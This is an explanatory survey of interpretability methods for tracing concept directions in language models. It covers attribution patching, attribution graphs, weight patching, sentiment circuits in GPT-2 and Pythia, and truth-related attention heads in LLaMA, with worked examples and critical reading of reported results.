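The vector $r=W^{\top}\hat d$ in the formula for a head's direct attribution is the direction in the head's input that determines how much it writes along $\hat d$. In two dimensions, let $\hat d=(1,0)$ and let $W$ have rows $(0,2)$ and $(1,0)$, so $r=(0,2)$. For an input $x=(0.3,\,1.5)$, the head writes $(3.0,\,0.3)$, whose projection on $\hat d$ is 3.0, the same as $r\cdot x$. Because $r$ is perpendicular to $\hat d$ here, searching earlier layers for components that write along $\hat d$ would miss the input this head uses to write along $\hat d$.

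One can repeat this step through earlier heads. If head 1 moves information from one token to a second, and head 2 moves it on to a third, the direction to look for at the first token is $W_1^{\top}W_2^{\top}\hat d$. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) uses this calculation to work back from differences between output logits, such as those for "she" and "he". The algebra is the same for a concept direction. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applies the step to sparse features, then compares the resulting vector with the model's vocabulary to list the tokens that would activate a later feature most if the head attended to them.

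The derivation treats the attention weights $A_{t,s}$ as constants, but in the model they depend on the residual stream through the query and key vectors and a softmax. A head's output is therefore a product of two quantities that both change with the input, and no fixed matrix describes it. With the weights fixed at their values on a particular prompt, the output is linear in the head's inputs, and the transpose traces a direction back through the head exactly.

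This kind of trace shows what a head moved but not why it attended there. If a head reads the same amount along $r$ in positive and negative reviews and differs only in how strongly it attends to the adjective, tracing $r$ back leads to components that behave identically in both. Attention scores can also be traced, because each score before the softmax is a product of the residual stream at two positions and a fixed matrix. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies, from a single run, the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend from one token to another.

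Ignoring layer normalisation while tracing mostly distorts the length of $r$, and so the estimate of how much a component contributes. It barely changes the direction to search for. Dunefsky and Cohan computed vectors with and without differentiating through the normalisation layers and found cosine similarities of at least 0.998. They also proved that, for randomly drawn directions, the average angle between the two versions is less than about 4 degrees in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

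### Gradients of the projection

An MLP layer has no fixed matrix to transpose, because each neuron's activation depends nonlinearly on the stream. It does have a derivative. For a layer with input vectors $k_i$ and output vectors $v_i$,

$$\nabla_x\big(\hat d\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)=\sum_i\sigma'(k_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot\hat d)\,k_i$$

The gradient of an MLP layer's output along the concept direction, taken with respect to the layer's input, is a weighted sum of the neurons' input vectors, so it shows which inputs activate them. A neuron gets a larger weight if its output vector lies along the concept direction and its activation is sensitive to its input on this prompt. For an attention head with fixed attention weights, the same calculation gives $A_{t,s}\,r$, where $r$ is the concept direction multiplied by the transposed OV matrix. This gradient is exact because the head is linear once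 its attention weights are fixed. Dunefsky and Cohan trace a direction back along a path by multiplying by the transposed OV matrix at each head and taking a gradient at each MLP layer.

Gradients are also much cheaper than patching. One backward pass gives the gradient of $P$ with respect to every earlier activation, and replacing an activation $a$ with $a'$ changes the projection by roughly

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}$$

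This approximation is called attribution patching. *Attribution Patching* proposes it for models too large to patch one component at a time. Researchers have also used gradients to look for the sparse features that trigger refusal.

The estimate assumes that the effect is linear from $a$ to $a'$. Take a neuron whose activation is its input when positive and zero otherwise, with $v\cdot\hat d=0.2$. Its input is −1 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, so its true effect on the projection is 0.6. The estimate is zero if the gradient is taken on the corrupted prompt, where the neuron is off, and 0.8 if it is taken on the clean prompt. Averaging the gradient over a series of points between the two removes most of this error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses this method to build a graph in the opposite direction, from a concept vector that the experimenters add to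 the stream towards the components that read it. It increases the vector's strength $s$ from zero and scores each sparse feature's importance by how strongly the feature responds to $s$ and how strongly the model's eventual decision responds to the feature.

Gradients also cover positions where a probe is not applied. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimated the effect of removing one sparse feature at a time, both from the change in a probe's score at the last token and from gradients at all positions. In many cases the probe estimate showed little or no effect where the gradient estimate was substantial, almost always because the feature was never active at the last token. Where the two estimates had the same sign, the probe estimate was too large by a median factor of 7.5 to 11. The change in a probe's score when a feature is removed is therefore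 a poor substitute for tracing the feature's effect through the model.

### Attribution graphs

A full trace has to follow many paths at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic to do this for a single prompt. They replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose sparse features read the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the real output, and fix attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values from that prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

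$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all linear routes, through heads and the residual stream, from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 1.2.

These graphs can have millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the parts with the most influence on the final node. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. Tracing stops at error terms, because they have no incoming edges. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on about half of a test set that excluded easy prompts. The graphs also miss effects on where attention heads attend. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no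 influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

In their work, the final node is a token's logit. A graph can also end at any linear function of the residual stream, and the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) accepts any direction as a target. Palit and colleagues use a probe's score, $\hat d\cdot x$ at one layer and position, as the target and call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. The resulting graph shows why a concept became detectable in a prompt, whether or not the concept affects the next word.

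### Concept and output in Gemma and Llama

Palit and colleagues applied the method to two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and four concepts. They used difference-in-means directions at the last token, from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples each:

- Toxicity: toxic sentences against detoxified rewrites of the same sentences.
- Sentiment: positive against negative film reviews.
- Reasoning: questions that require combining several facts against questions that require recalling one.
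- Truthfulness: true against false statements about cities, translations and other facts.

Among the layers where the probe's accuracy was close to its best, they chose the one where the average score on positive examples rose most steeply, reasoning that the model is building the direction there. They did not simply choose the most accurate layer, because later layers may only carry forward what earlier ones computed.

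For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph ending at the probe's score and another ending at the next token's logit. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, those found only in the token graph, or those in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Model and concept (layer) | Original score | Probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
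|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (22) | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment (21) | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning (15) | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness (14) | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity (14) | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
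| Llama, sentiment (15) | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning (9) | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness (1) | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

The clearest result is for toxicity in Gemma. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next tokens. Removing about 347 token-only features changed every next token but lowered the score by only 0.7. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output are separable computations.

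The shared features weaken that conclusion. In Gemma, removing about 166 of them lowered the toxicity score by 66.0, slightly more than removing the probe-only features did, and changed 38% of the next tokens. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 38.9 out of 41.9 and changed two thirds of the next tokens, while removing the probe-only features lowered it by only 12.0 but still changed a quarter of them. The shared features also had the larger effect for reasoning, and the probe-only features had the larger effect only for sentiment. The two toxicity drops add up to more than the original score, so they don't divide it neatly between the two sets.

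Part of the separation also follows from how they chose the sets. The probe-only features are those that the token graph left out as unimportant for the next token, so if that graph is accurate, removing them should rarely change the token. The test is therefore better evidence that the graphs are accurate than that the computations are separate. Likewise, a graph that ends at the logit can include features from layers after the one the probe reads, and removing those cannot change the probe's score. The share of changed tokens also misses removals that shift the probabilities considerably without changing the top token. The baseline is the untouched model, whereas Tiwari and colleagues also removed an equal number of random features. That control would help to show whether deleting any few hundred features is enough to change every token.

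The Llama results add little. The truthfulness probe was right 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so there was hardly a truth direction to trace. Its graph had only about 11 probe-only features, and removing them left the score at 0.11. Removing the probe-only features for sentiment moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, far past zero, though Palit and colleagues describe this as the correct direction of change. For toxicity, removing the shared features raised the score.

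### The features behind each probe

To find out which features mattered across prompts, Palit and colleagues took 100 prompts per concept and recorded which of 100 strongly active features were present in each. They then fitted a linear model to predict the probe's margin (the distance of its score from the decision threshold) from these records.

For toxicity in Gemma, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half the prompts, and the predicted margin shifted by more than 17 points when one was active. The rank correlation between predicted and actual margins stayed above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10. The toxicity direction in this model thus seems to depend largely on individual words. This is surprising because the paired data were meant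 to isolate harmful intent, but a detoxified rewrite also removes such words.

The most useful feature for sentiment was present in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it marks the style of film reviews. They describe the same first-layer feature as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity graphs, so at least one of these labels is incomplete. Another feature responded to positive superlatives, but also to the same words inside proper names. The linear model explained at most 23% of the variation in the sentiment margin, and 8% at the layer they traced. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment in reviews depends on negation and metaphor across a whole sentence, which a list of present features can't capture.

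The reasoning features followed the format of the questions. One responded to constructions such as "formal or casual" and appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. For truthfulness, the leading features included one for city and country names, which Palit and colleagues interpret as a detector of geographic mismatches and hence of falsehoods. But a feature that responds only to place names can't distinguish "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" from "The capital of Japan is Osaka", so it may reflect the topics in the training data more than whether statements are true. Palit and colleagues warn that probes may pick up stylistic properties of their data.

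### Predicting probe accuracy from the shape of a graph

Palit and colleagues also built graphs at every layer and described each with 35 numbers, such as its density and how concentrated its influence was in a few nodes. They averaged these over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer, then trained a model of many small decision trees to predict the probe's accuracy at that layer. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. A baseline that used only the layer reached 0.08. Accurate layers tended to have denser graphs with stronger edges and more concentrated influence. This pattern was clear for toxicity but weak for truthfulness, where only density differed significantly among five selected measures.

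This result needs some caution, because the predictor was trained on layers next to the held-out layers it was tested on. From the middle layers on, graphs at adjacent layers shared about 90% of their features, and adjacent probes usually have similar accuracy, so the predictor may partly have interpolated between layers. In Llama, the overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average accuracy, with a confidence interval that included zero. When the predictor was tested on an entirely new concept in Llama, correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. The shape of a graph seems to help predict probe quality in one model, but there is no good evidence yet that this holds in others.

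### Weight patching

All these methods assess a component by what it does during a run. A head that gathers a signal from twenty earlier neurons can look as important as all of them combined, even though it computed none of the signal. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) tries to distinguish components that hold an ability from those that only pass on its results. It runs a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same prompt, and copies the tuned weights of one head or neuron into the base model.

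Its target is an internal direction. Sun and colleagues subtract the tuned model's average stream without an instruction from its average with one, and use the layer where adding this vector to the base model best restores the instructed behaviour. If $F$ is the similarity between the stream and that vector, the effect of component $c$ is

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights for }c)-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}$$

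averaged over prompts. For comparison, they also patched activations, inserting the tuned model's output for $c$ into the base model's run.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the top heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons damaged it more, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons may carry the ability and that the heads collect and route the neurons' output. When they used gradients to trace back from the top 20 heads, the neurons they reached overlapped with those from weight patching by 35% on average across six instructions.

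Ranking neurons by swapping only the weights that determine their activation recovered much of the full ranking, while swapping only their output vectors recovered far less. Instruction tuning seems to have worked mainly by changing when these neurons activate, and much less by changing what they output.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well gradients approximate weight patching, by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of $F$. The approximate and exact lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 66–68%. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3B model but 49% in the 13B model. Exact patching of the neurons in the 13B model took about 20 days of computing, while the gradient version took 28 seconds. The approximation is useful for choosing candidates, though it misses about half of the top neurons in the 13B model.

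Weight patching needs two models that differ in the ability being studied. Where the base model already represents a concept, as Su and colleagues found when they compared the heads for four concepts before and after instruction tuning, the method may have little to locate. The tuned model also differs from its base in many other ways, and only six of the tested instructions produced a direction strong enough to use. In the capital-letters case, no single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, and performance collapsed abruptly only after Sun and colleagues removed a group of them.

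## Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced a sentiment direction to specific attention heads, apparently the first time anyone had done this for a concept direction. They used GPT-2 small for template film reviews and two larger models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, for harder tasks. They found a direction on simple text, checked that it affected the models' answers, and then looked for the heads involved.

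### Five estimates of the direction

They generated the reviews from 85 adjectives and eight verbs, keeping 30 of the adjectives and all the verbs for testing, and fitted directions to the activations at the adjective. Besides the difference in means, logistic regression and principal component analysis, they tried k-means and distributed alignment search (DAS). K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. DAS chooses the direction by its effect on the model's answers.

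DAS relies on directional patching, a narrower form of activation patching that swaps only the part of an activation along one direction. If $x$ is the activation on the original prompt and $x'$ the activation on a prompt with the opposite sentiment, the patched activation is

$$x_{\text{patched}}=x-(\hat d\cdot x)\,\hat d+(\hat d\cdot x')\,\hat d$$

With $\hat d=(1,0)$, $x=(3,2)$ and $x'=(-1,5)$, the swap gives $(-1,2)$. The projection now matches the opposite prompt's, and the perpendicular part is unchanged. DAS uses gradient descent to search for the direction in which this swap shifts the model's answer the most.

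At the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73, for K-means and DAS, to 0.99, for the difference in means and logistic regression. Tigges and colleagues regard all five as noisy estimates of a single direction, but a similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees. If a component writes exactly along the K-means direction, projecting its output onto the DAS direction captures only 73% of the output's magnitude.

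The directions also identified emotional words in ordinary web text. GPT-4 labelled the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of projections. Its labels matched the sign of the projection for 78% of tokens with the K-means direction and 89% with the logistic regression direction. Tokens in the middle of the range were mostly neutral.

### Swapping sentiment in real reviews

The next test used Pythia-1.4B and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. Tigges and colleagues kept the test phrases that the model classified correctly and formed 460 pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens. They swapped the projections onto the sentiment direction within each pair at one layer. All the directions came from the template reviews. The table gives each method's result at its best layer.

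| Direction | Template reviews: answers flipped | Real reviews: answers flipped | Real reviews: change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Changing a single number per position at one layer was therefore enough to reverse the answer for about half of the real reviews, but only with the DAS direction. The simpler methods flipped 12–17%. DAS may have found the direction the model uses, with the other methods slightly off. It may also have found a direction that disturbs the model in ways that normal text doesn't. Tigges and colleagues mention this risk and kept logistic regression as a check. On the template reviews, the DAS swap moved the logit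 difference by 109.8%, slightly more than changing the whole prompt would have, which is one reason to take the risk seriously.

When DAS chose a plane or a three-dimensional space instead of a line, the share of flipped answers on the real reviews fell to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively. The extra dimensions helped only on the kind of text used for training. The swaps also transferred best at layers near the middle of the model, which suggests that the direction is not merely a property of the word embeddings.

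### The nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the template reviews to find heads with an important direct effect on the final output. They then made those heads the receivers and searched for earlier heads that affected the output through them. In this search, they always measured effects by the logit difference between positive and negative words such as "great" and "terrible". They used the projection onto the sentiment direction only afterwards.

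Four heads each changed the logit difference by at least 5%: 8.5 (layer 8, head 5), 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. All four write at the final "is". Heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 attend mostly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie", in "This movie is", and 9.2 attends there too. That was unexpected, because "movie" is neutral and appears in every review.

A second round of path patching, with heads 8.5 and 9.2 as receivers, found heads 7.1 and 7.5. These attend from "movie" back to the adjective and verb, and write what they read into the residual stream at "movie". Patching them through the two later heads shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. Patching at other positions had no such effect. A lower threshold added three weaker heads, for a total of nine of 144.

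| Heads | Where they write | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Final "is" | Second "movie" |
| 9.2 | Final "is" | Adjective and second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Final "is" | Adjective and verb |

The sentiment at the adjective seems to come from the embedding. The model's answer did not depend on anything other components added at the adjective or verb. K-means clusters fitted to the adjectives' embeddings classified held-out adjectives by sentiment perfectly and verbs with 83% accuracy. For adverbs in a different template, accuracy was 50% at the embeddings, which is chance, and 84% at layer 6. So in the film reviews the model largely looks up a word's sentiment and copies it forward, while other text may need more computation.

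To test the role of the sentiment direction, they patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb, which flipped 97% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of answers and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. The share of flipped answers exaggerates the gap. The logit difference seems to be on a scale where 0% is the original prompt and 100% the opposite one, so answers tend to flip at around 50%. A reduction of 54.8% is just past that point, and one of 75% is well past it. Measured by logit difference, the direction accounts for 73% of the circuit's effect (54.8 out of 75).

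That supports the conclusion of Tigges and colleagues that the direction accounts for most of the circuit's effect. A quarter of the circuit's effect comes from other directions, and a quarter of the full difference between the prompts comes from outside the circuit. Because they scored heads by their effect on the answer, their results don't show what share of the projection at "movie" was written by 7.1 or 7.5. That would require a direct attribution like the one in the worked example.

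### Storage at commas, full stops and names

The heads that write at "movie" are an example of what Tigges and colleagues call the summarisation motif, in which the model gathers sentiment at a neutral token and later heads read it from there. They looked for the motif in a harder task, where a story describes two people with opposite attitudes to parties, invites both to a gala, and ends with one of them feeling "very". The right continuation is "excited" or "nervous", depending on which person the last sentence names. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model they found that could do the task.

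In this model, sentiment passes through two sets of neutral tokens. Several heads attend from the repeated name and from "feels" to the comma after the phrase about that person (as in "John hates parties,"). Head 12.17 was by far the most important of those that only do this. Later heads, such as 17.19 and 22.5, then attend from the last token to the name and to "feels" and push the answer towards "excited" or "nervous". Three other heads do both jobs. Tigges and colleagues didn't fully identify the components that write sentiment at the comma, so the trace doesn't reach back to the words themselves.

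They measured how much the comma matters by swapping the value vectors (what the heads read at each token) between stories with opposite attitudes, while holding all attention weights fixed so that the heads could not attend elsewhere. Swapping the whole phrase, comma included, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the words before the comma, such as "John hates parties", lowered it by 38%, and swapping only the comma, which has no sentiment of its own, lowered it by 37%.

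In a variant with full stops instead of commas, they inserted irrelevant text after each person's preference, such as a description of a red hat. They then compared the effect of patching the full stop with the effect of patching the phrase before it:

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stop ÷ effect of phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The further back the phrase was, the more the model relied on the full stop relative to the phrase. The pattern is interesting, but it comes from four lengths of one template, and a ratio can't show whether the full stop gained influence or the phrase lost it. Tigges and colleagues call it a first step and suggest that such storage may matter more in models with longer contexts.

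### The figures for real reviews

For natural text, they returned to the Treebank with Pythia-2.8B. They kept reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Removing random directions changed each by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points and the logit difference by 18%.

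The abstract reports these results as 76% and 36%, which are shares of the model's above-chance accuracy. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would give 50%, so the model was 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points (76% of 50), and removing it at commas lowered it by 18 (36% of 50). The loss at commas is therefore 18/38, or 47%, of the loss from removing the direction everywhere, which is the abstract's "nearly half".

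Commas account for a smaller share of the effect when it is measured by logit difference, 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. Accuracy can exaggerate a small change on reviews that were close to the threshold. Both figures are still large for a token that reviewers don't place with sentiment in mind. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation reduced accuracy by 19 points and the logit difference by 17%, almost the same as removing only the sentiment direction. This suggests that the model uses little else at commas for this task.

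### Punctuation in later models

Later work has mostly used other tasks to test whether models store information at punctuation, with mixed results. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if zeroing the activations at the full stops and question mark ruined accuracy, and as sufficient if zeroing all the other activations did not. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

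The GPT-2 figure should be read cautiously because much of it comes from the question mark. In the prompts Chauhan and colleagues show, that is the last token, where one would expect a model's answer to form in late layers anyway. Their swaps at the first full stop are a better test of storage. They inserted the activation from the full stop of a different prompt and asked about that prompt's first sentence. In GPT-2, answers followed the inserted full stop most often at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the share jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The swaps had little effect on Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that context length may explain the difference, but the three models also differ in size and training, so this comparison can't settle that. If anything, Gemma's result is evidence against the idea that longer contexts bring more storage at punctuation.

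Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that removing articles, commas and other minor words from prompts lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and BABILong-4k, a long-text task. This is consistent with such tokens carrying context, but the unnatural text left by deleting them could also lower scores by itself. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) looks beyond sentiment. It trains decoders on the activation at the full stop after a five-item list or a two-clause sentence, and intervenes to replace a single item, subject or object. For sentiment, the evidence for storage at commas still comes mainly from Pythia-2.8B.

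### Negation and the MLP layers

In GPT-2 small, the projection of "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" onto the sentiment direction changes from negative to positive as the model processes the sentence. Tigges and colleagues compared the negated word's projection at the first and tenth layers in 27 such examples. The sign changed in 78% of them when they found the direction with principal component analysis, and in all of them when they used logistic regression. One or more components between those layers must write strongly enough along the direction to reverse the word's own sentiment.

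They suspected that MLP layers play a part but concentrated on attention heads, and their evidence about MLPs consists of examples. They compared every neuron's output vector with the sentiment direction and examined some of the neurons with the most extreme cosine similarities. One in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation. Others, in layers 5 and 6, respond to negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", or to "but" after "not bad". Because they chose these neurons by their weights, the examples don't show how much each neuron writes along the sentiment direction on real text.

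They also looked for what triggers the "hesitate" neuron by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". The difference in its input came mainly from heads 1.0, 3.10 and 3.11 and from MLP layer 2. Head 1.0 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". A few neurons made up most of MLP layer 2's contribution, including one that is active on "hesitate" after "always" and inactive after "not". This outlines a route from the word "not" through an early head and an MLP layer to a neuron that writes along the sentiment direction. They didn't measure how much of the sign change the route accounts for.

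Two later studies of GPT-2 put negation in different layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) compared sentences about ability, such as those with "can jump" and "cannot jump", by measuring how much the probability of the same next word changed. The most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6. Zeroing them weakened the model's response to negation on held-out sentences of the same type, but slightly strengthened it on 360 natural pairs from an outside benchmark, xNot360. This reversal makes it hard to call these heads a general negation circuit. The paper's "rescue" test doesn't settle whether they are one, because it inserted activations from the affirmative sentence, which pushed the model further from the negated reading.

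Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched whole layers and measured the effect with a sentiment probe on the final layer. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, which fits the finding that the template circuit starts from the words' embeddings. Simple negation, intensified negation and sarcasm all peaked at layer 11, the last. Hatua concludes that the model integrates context late. However, patching a whole layer next to the probe would have a large effect regardless of which layer handled the negation. Thirteen of the 15 context types tested had nearly the same top three layers (9, 10 and 11), as expected if the probe's position mattered more than the type of context.

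One of the three studies measured the projection at the negated word, another the probability of the next word, and the third a probe's output at the end. Their results don't contradict one another, but none of the studies identifies the components that reverse the sentiment direction. Palit and colleagues' sentiment graphs for Gemma-2-2B explained little of the probe's margin, and the researchers also suggested negation as a likely reason.

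### How much of sentiment one direction covers

Tigges and colleagues asked whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the largest component shared by several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events, in four tones and for four audiences, 3,536 texts in all. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation on the negative text from the activation on the positive one, then averaged these differences to get the shared sentiment direction.

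On held-out events, the average difference for each family of styles was almost perfectly aligned with that direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But the shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the individual differences. For a difference of length 10 and a share of 20%, the projection onto the direction has length 4.5 and the remainder has length 8.9. Averaging hides the remainder because the parts specific to each event cancel out.

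Part of the remainder comes from the wording of individual events, since a positive and a negative account differ in more than sentiment, but some of it varies with style. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify which tone or audience a difference came from, with accuracy 5 to 36 percentage points higher than with shuffled labels. Adding the tone-related part to Llama's activations made its output match the target tone better in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. A list of the components that write the shared direction would therefore explain the average shift from negative to positive, but could miss a component whose contribution depends on whether the text is formal or casual.

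Nor does the data settle whether sentiment is one direction with two ends or two separate directions. If $p$ marks positive words and $n$ marks negative ones, then

$$\tfrac12(p+n)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(p-n)$$

describe the same plane as "emotional or not" and "positive or negative". Tigges and colleagues did find a direction for emotional words in general, so both descriptions fit. The choice affects a trace: a neuron that writes only along $n$ has a single role in the first description, but in the second it appears as a writer of emotionality that also writes against positive sentiment.

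## The truth of statements

In the film reviews, GPT-2 small could start computing sentiment from individual words, because "horrible" is negative in almost any sentence. But no single word makes "The city of Chicago is in Canada" false, so some component has to combine the two names with what the model has learned about geography. Other components may then carry the result to later tokens. A trace of a truth direction therefore has to separate the components that compute whether a statement is true from those that only pass the answer on.

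### Attention heads that predict truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for individual attention heads whose outputs distinguish true answers from false ones. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair, then trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

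Many heads in each layer scored about 50%, which is chance. A minority did much better, mostly in the early to middle layers, and the best (head 18 in layer 14) reached 83.3%. The data were apparently split by pair rather than by question, so answers to the same question could appear on both sides of the split, which may have raised these accuracies somewhat.

They ranked the heads by accuracy, kept the top 48 (under 5% of the total) and shifted their outputs while the model wrote its answers:

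$$x_h \;\to\; x_h+\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is a unit truth direction for head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ is a strength that they set to 15. The difference in means worked better than the probe's weights as $\theta_h$. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | True answers, before | True answers, after | True × informative, before | True × informative, after |
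|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% | 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The last two columns multiply the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can score well on truth alone by replying "I have no comment". The paper's best-known figures, 32.5% and 65.1% for Alpaca, are these products, although the abstract describes them as truthfulness. The gains are large, but giving LLaMA-7B example questions and answers in the prompt raised its combined score to 49.5%, more than the intervention did. The intervention also barely changed the model's multiple-choice accuracy (25.7% before, 25.9% after).

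The choice of heads and directions mattered. In a separate comparison, shifting the selected heads gave a combined score of 42.3%, while shifting all heads gave 35.4% and shifting along random directions gave 31.2%. But this doesn't show that the selected heads compute truth, because a head's output can predict truth if the head copied the answer from a token where earlier components had computed it. Consistent with this, a single probe trained on the outputs of all the heads together reached 84.4%, only 1.1 points more than the best head alone. If the heads supplied independent evidence, pooling them should have helped more. Li and colleagues don't claim to explain the mechanism.

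The probes also don't share a direction. Each probe reads the 128 numbers that a head in LLaMA-7B produces before an output matrix $Q_h$ maps them into the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. How much the head writes along a residual-stream direction $\hat d$ depends on the component of those numbers along $Q_h^{\top}\hat d$, and the probe's direction $\theta_h$ need not align with that vector. In two dimensions, for example, if $\theta_h=(1,0)$ and $Q_h^{\top}\hat d=(0,1)$, the probe could classify every statement correctly even if the head writes nothing about truth along $\hat d$. The 48 selected heads may write along 48 unrelated directions.

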